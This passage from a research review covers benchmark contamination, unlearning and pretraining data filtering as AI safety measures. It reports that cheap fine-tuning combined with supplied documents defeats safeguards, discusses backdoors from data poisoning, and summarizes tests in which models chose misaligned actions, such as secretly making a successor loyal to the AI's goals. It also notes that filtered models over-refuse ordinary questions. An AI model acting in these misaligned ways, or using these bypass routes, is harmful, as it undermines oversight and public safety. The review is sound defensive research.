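The strict definition of "clean" in *When Benchmarks Leak* excludes even paraphrases of the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that this standard is hard to meet. They searched for semantic duplicates, their term for training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a different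 program that does the same thing.

Researchers searched all the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and a random 1 percent of its pretraining data. They found semantic duplicates of every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76 percent of the problems in a test from the programming competition site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

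To measure how contamination affects scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the fine-tuning with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates of benchmark puzzles. The duplicates covered half of MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning puzzles. The table shows how many percentage points higher the contaminated models scored than the clean ones.

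| Model | Puzzles with duplicates in the training data | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Most of the gain extended to puzzles without duplicates. An auditor with only the contaminated Olmo model who compared its scores on the two halves of the test would therefore find an advantage of about 5.5 points and miss the other 11.4. Held-out questions from the same test can't replace a clean model when training on some questions improves performance on the rest.

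Wei and colleagues found little of this transfer, perhaps because all their inserted text together made up less than 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. In the MuSR experiment, duplicates made up 5 percent of the fine-tuning data. Spiesberger and colleagues based that rate on how often duplicates of MBPP questions occur, but they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. The experiment therefore shows how much duplicates at that rate could inflate scores, but not how much contamination inflated Olmo's published scores. Part of Olmo's 11.4 points came from the clean model getting worse at the other puzzles in the second half of fine-tuning.

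Whether practice of this kind counts as contamination depends on how people interpret the score. If they use it as evidence that a model can reason about unfamiliar problems, the clean model should be trained without semantic duplicates. If they want to know whether a model can write routine Python, examples of flattening lists are legitimate training data. Removing all of them would make the clean model worse at programming and the comparison misleading. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably want to train models on all common tasks, but ask them to say so when they report results.

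### SWE-bench Verified

Commercial models don't come with a matching model trained without the benchmark data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows what an audit can establish without one. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. Both the problems and their solutions are public.

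OpenAI found convincing evidence that GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had been exposed to some of the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question the three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details that they could know only from training. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given away too much, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

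Faulty problems provided evidence that exposure raised scores. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found that 59.4 percent had serious flaws, such as tests that required a particular function name the task never mentioned. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework involved.

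If GPT-5.2 produced all 31 solutions only because of exposure during training, that exposure raised its score by 6.2 percentage points. The true effect could be smaller, since the model may have guessed some of the missing details, or larger, since exposure may also have helped with ordinary problems. OpenAI's conclusion that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training is plausible, but the audit didn't measure how much of any improvement came from exposure.

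Even with unlimited compute, OpenAI would have to decide what to leave out of the clean model's training data. Deleting the 500 problems and their fixes would still leave Django's release notes and later versions of its code, which contain some of the same information. Deleting those too would make the model worse at working with current versions of Django, a skill its users want.

A developer can instead move to a less exposed test. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting results on a second test from the same field alongside the main one. A rise on the main test alone would be a warning sign, but the two tests may differ in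 other ways, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how much contamination changed the score.

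## Whether a model that never saw dangerous data is a safe target

When a person asks a company to delete her records, retraining the model without them ensures that they have no further effect on it, which is what she wants. A government worried about biological weapons wants the model not to help anyone make one. Retraining without the relevant data does not ensure this, because it depends on what the model can and will agree to do, regardless of where it learned to do it.

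A model retrained without dangerous data can still give dangerous answers, as the fitted line shows. Suppose the three points were (1,2), (2,4) and (3,6), and that answering 6 at x = 3 were dangerous. Refitting without the third point leaves the slope at 2, so the new line still gives the dangerous answer even though the deleted point had no influence on it. Similarly, a model retrained without a hundred virology papers could still give dangerous answers if the textbooks and review articles in the remaining data support the same conclusions.

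Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, call privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because a company can identify the records it has to remove. They regard knowledge spread over many documents as harder to remove, and knowledge that is dangerous only when certain people use it as harder still. Abilities that arise from combining many harmless skills are the hardest to remove, since no list of training examples corresponds to them. Knowledge of dangerous biology falls somewhere between these extremes. Developers can at least try to leave the relevant documents out of training, and several groups have now done so and tested the resulting models.

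### Models trained without dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. To filter the training data, they had another model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous topics. The strong version of the filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms. A weaker version passed those documents to a classifier, which decided whether to drop each one. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

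The evaluation used the biology questions in WMDP, but they had to be adapted because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original set. One version kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions, shown without the options, and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Guessing scores 25 percent on both.

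The unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent with the answer options and 36.3 percent without them. The strongly filtered model scored 35.4 and 24.4 percent, while its average on four general tests was only half a point lower. With the options, then, a model trained on very little of this material beat guessing by about 10 points. Some of that margin may come from skill at multiple-choice tests or from documents the filter missed. Either way, this reference model would not meet a benchmark that defines perfect unlearning as a score of 25 percent.

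Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, made a similar comparison at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with and without the harmful ones. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, measured against guessing:

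(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42 percent of the model's advantage over guessing when the model could see the answer options, and all of it when the model couldn't. Anthropic's unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so its results are weak evidence about models that know a lot. Those results also show that choosing what to remove is hard. Adding the classifier that was best at recognising purpose-written harmful documents as a second check on real data slightly raised the model's score on the harmful questions.

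Filtering seems to have more effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When the filter hid individual medical tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Dropping whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute.

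Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect viral proteins. Going from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both models improved by about 0.23. However, most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, and performance on some other families barely changed. Removing every protein labelled as viral therefore left considerable ability to make predictions about viruses.

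### Further training on the removed subject

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens about the removed subject, in 10,000 updates, and found them more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

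Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the original training data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred updates can probably run thousands, but argue that the real obstacle is finding good training material. That is plausible for knowledge only a few experts hold, but much less so for published data. In the protein experiments, further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 and used less than half a percent of the original training compute.

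Developers can make a model that resists learning dangerous material better than one that never trained on it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the 20% of the training text most closely related to medicine. In one version, they also interrupted ordinary training every 50 updates for one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which trained the model to predict them worse. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

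| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering plus gradient ascent during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, gradient ascent multiplied the training needed for relearning by 20. The model's loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions than the model with filtering alone. Retrain equivalence doesn't allow a model to relearn more slowly than one that never saw the data, though a developer who plans to publish the weights would have good reason to want this.

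A barrier twenty times higher than the one from filtering alone can still be low in absolute terms. Training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute on one GPU, while the attack on a model that was only filtered takes under two seconds. The ability to predict medical papers is probably easier to recover than medical expertise, since part of it is vocabulary and style. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack for longer, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one.

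### Producing what was never in the data

Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can complete texts word for word without having seen those exact texts in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated the result with a model that did this for 74.4 percent of the test sequences. Their experiment changed 1.1 billion of the 210 billion training tokens, so the model presumably learned the sequences from altered or partial copies. A developer who deleted every exact match of a text and retrained could therefore end up with a model that still recites it.

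The developer arguably chose the wrong forget set, since concept deletion would have covered the altered copies too. Even so, the retrained model's safety depends on how thoroughly the developer searched for data to remove. The experiment planted its material deliberately, so it also doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary web text.

A model can know things that no single training document states. Cooper and colleagues distinguish information that can be observed directly in the training data from information latent in patterns across it, and point out that retraining targets only the first kind. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost its knowledge of particular security exploits but reconstructs them from basic programming concepts. How often this happens in practice is uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still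 lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

Users can also supply the missing information. Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a language model can provide harmful information that it didn't learn in training. Answering questions from supplied text is a general skill that developers want models to have, so a model can use the facts that the developer removed if a prompt or search tool provides them. This applies to a perfectly retrained model as much as to an unlearned one.

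*Deep Ignorance* tested the argument with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupts how the model handles the topic wherever the information comes from. None of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

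O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the information may gain little from having a model read it to them. This is a good reply when the danger lies in a single fact, but a weaker one when the model would combine several sources, explain them to a beginner and find mistakes in a plan. O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private, because they could connect a filtered model to a restricted library only for approved researchers.

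### Poisoned data

The retrained model is a much better safety target when the danger comes from identifiable bad examples. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses an arbitrary trigger, so nothing in the clean data connects it with the harmful response. If the developer finds and removes all the poisoned examples, a model retrained on the remaining data cannot learn the connection. An unlearning method that matches this model therefore removes both the poisoned data's influence and the backdoor.

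Unlearning methods often fall short of retraining without the data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested practical methods on image classifiers and language models against three kinds of poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse in general, targeted poisoning changes its output in chosen cases, and Gaussian poisoning adds random noise to some training examples. The methods failed to remove the effects of all three, even with a fairly large compute budget, and the researchers concluded that the methods offered limited benefit over retraining. *Potion* describes a method that worked against simple backdoors in small image classifiers, but this is weak evidence about language models.

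Gaussian poisoning does little harm. It is useful because it gives an exact test of whether a model still bears the influence of the altered examples. The tester keeps a record of the noise added to each one. Let ξ be that noise, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the original, clean example. The score is

score = (ξ · g) ÷ (σ × length of g).

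If the model never trained on the noisy example, ξ and g are independent and the score follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 2.33 only 1 percent of the time. If scores on the altered examples exceed 2.33 much more often, those examples still influence the model. The tester doesn't need to retrain, because the score's distribution for a retrained model is already known. When Bordt and Pawelczyk put such noise into their training run, the test detected it more often than chance throughout, and most easily in data from late in training.

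Even a perfectly repaired model will help a user write a fraudulent email if the clean one would have done so.

### Training with and without text about misaligned AI

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI systems that deceive or overpower people, including both fiction and research papers. Some researchers suspect that this text teaches models to do the same. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggested filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could do this.

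Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on matched models with 6.9 billion weights, each of which took about 20,000 GPU hours. Their filter flagged 9.3 percent of the main training data, including general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines, and they replaced it with repeats of other text. Two further models trained on unfiltered data plus invented documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

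The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users would want, such as secretly making a successor system loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

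| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI helped, but the model that never saw it was far from the best of the four. An unlearning method that matched that model perfectly would still leave a model that chose the misaligned action about 30% of the time. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions.

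Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the unfiltered model had no strong preference for misaligned actions, and the model with added bad examples had no preference. The models also answered multiple-choice questions before chat training, and those answers may not predict how an AI agent would act on real tasks.

The differences partly survived later training. All four models received the same training in following instructions and safety rules, and were then tested with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with added good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later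 training to target.

### Knowledge that protects

That result fits a wider concern that a model trained without data on a subject may also handle that subject badly. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to notice them or introduce them into the code it writes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists offensive and defensive cybersecurity as skills that a data filter may be unable to separate.

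Broad filters also remove plenty of harmless material. On a labelled set of scientific papers and web pages, the list of terms in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the documents about hazardous biology, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were about that subject. The small drop in general test scores suggests that losing the harmless documents did little damage overall, though it could still matter to a virologist whose questions those tests don't cover.

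A model that never saw dangerous data may be worse at refusing dangerous requests, depending on how fine a distinction it has to make. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. Filtering out whole documents instead made the model worse at this task, and it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The paper's explanation for the first result is that the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But filtered models were worse at telling two branches of medicine apart.

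Telling dangerous virology from ordinary virology is more like the second task. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model needs to know the dangerous answers in order to refuse precisely. They put a marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, then trained the model to give hazardous answers after the marker and to refuse the same questions without it. The company running the model never supplies the marker. A model trained only to refuse refused 97 of 166 questions from a standard virology test, while the model trained on both behaviors refused 33. The latter's accuracy on hazardous questions still fell from 79.2 to 17.9 percent.

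They also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Across 24 runs, the more hazardous knowledge a model kept, the more selectively it refused, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This supports their argument, although none of the models compared was trained from scratch on filtered data. The method also assumes that attackers never get the weights. Anyone who did would have a model containing all the dangerous answers, so keeping the knowledge looks more attractive for a closed model than for an open one.

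In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn from only a small share of documents, but works poorly for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 project that filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it in a safer context and added examples of refusals. The filtered models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. The 14-point improvement from filtering in *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that this rule has exceptions, but adding good examples helped much more there, which fits the rule.

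### What a safety standard would have to include

Barez and colleagues want safety evaluations of unlearning to examine three things that comparison with a retrained model does not cover. The first is whether the model can rebuild a removed ability indirectly, as with the programming concepts. The second is whether its remaining knowledge can combine into something harmful. The third is whether the ability stays unavailable when someone deliberately tries to recover it, including over long conversations and in unfamiliar settings. They warn against relying too heavily on any one test, since there are many ways to extract knowledge from a model.

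These checks need a threshold for how much ability is too dangerous, and developers already set such thresholds. According to *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or produce weapons of mass destruction. Such a threshold is about what people could do with a model's help, so it applies equally to a model that never saw the relevant papers. Suppose testers consider a model too dangerous if beginners using it complete more than 20 percent of a set of harmless practice tasks that require similar skills. If beginners complete 30 percent with the retrained model, an unlearned model that matches it exactly is still over the limit.

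Resistance to further training would also need an absolute limit. Knowing how much faster an unlearned model learns the subject than a retrained one doesn't show whether an attacker could afford to teach it to either. A limit in dollars would be more informative if it included the cost of obtaining suitable data and expert help, since the computing may cost less than $100.

The tests should also reflect the access that people will have. If a model is available only through a company's own interface, testers should try to misuse it through prompts, with whatever search tools the product includes. If the weights are published, testers should assume that attackers will remove any filters, train the model further and supply documents. They should try these together, since the combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. Testers should also measure how many legitimate questions the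 model refuses or gets wrong, because a model that knows nothing could meet all the other requirements.
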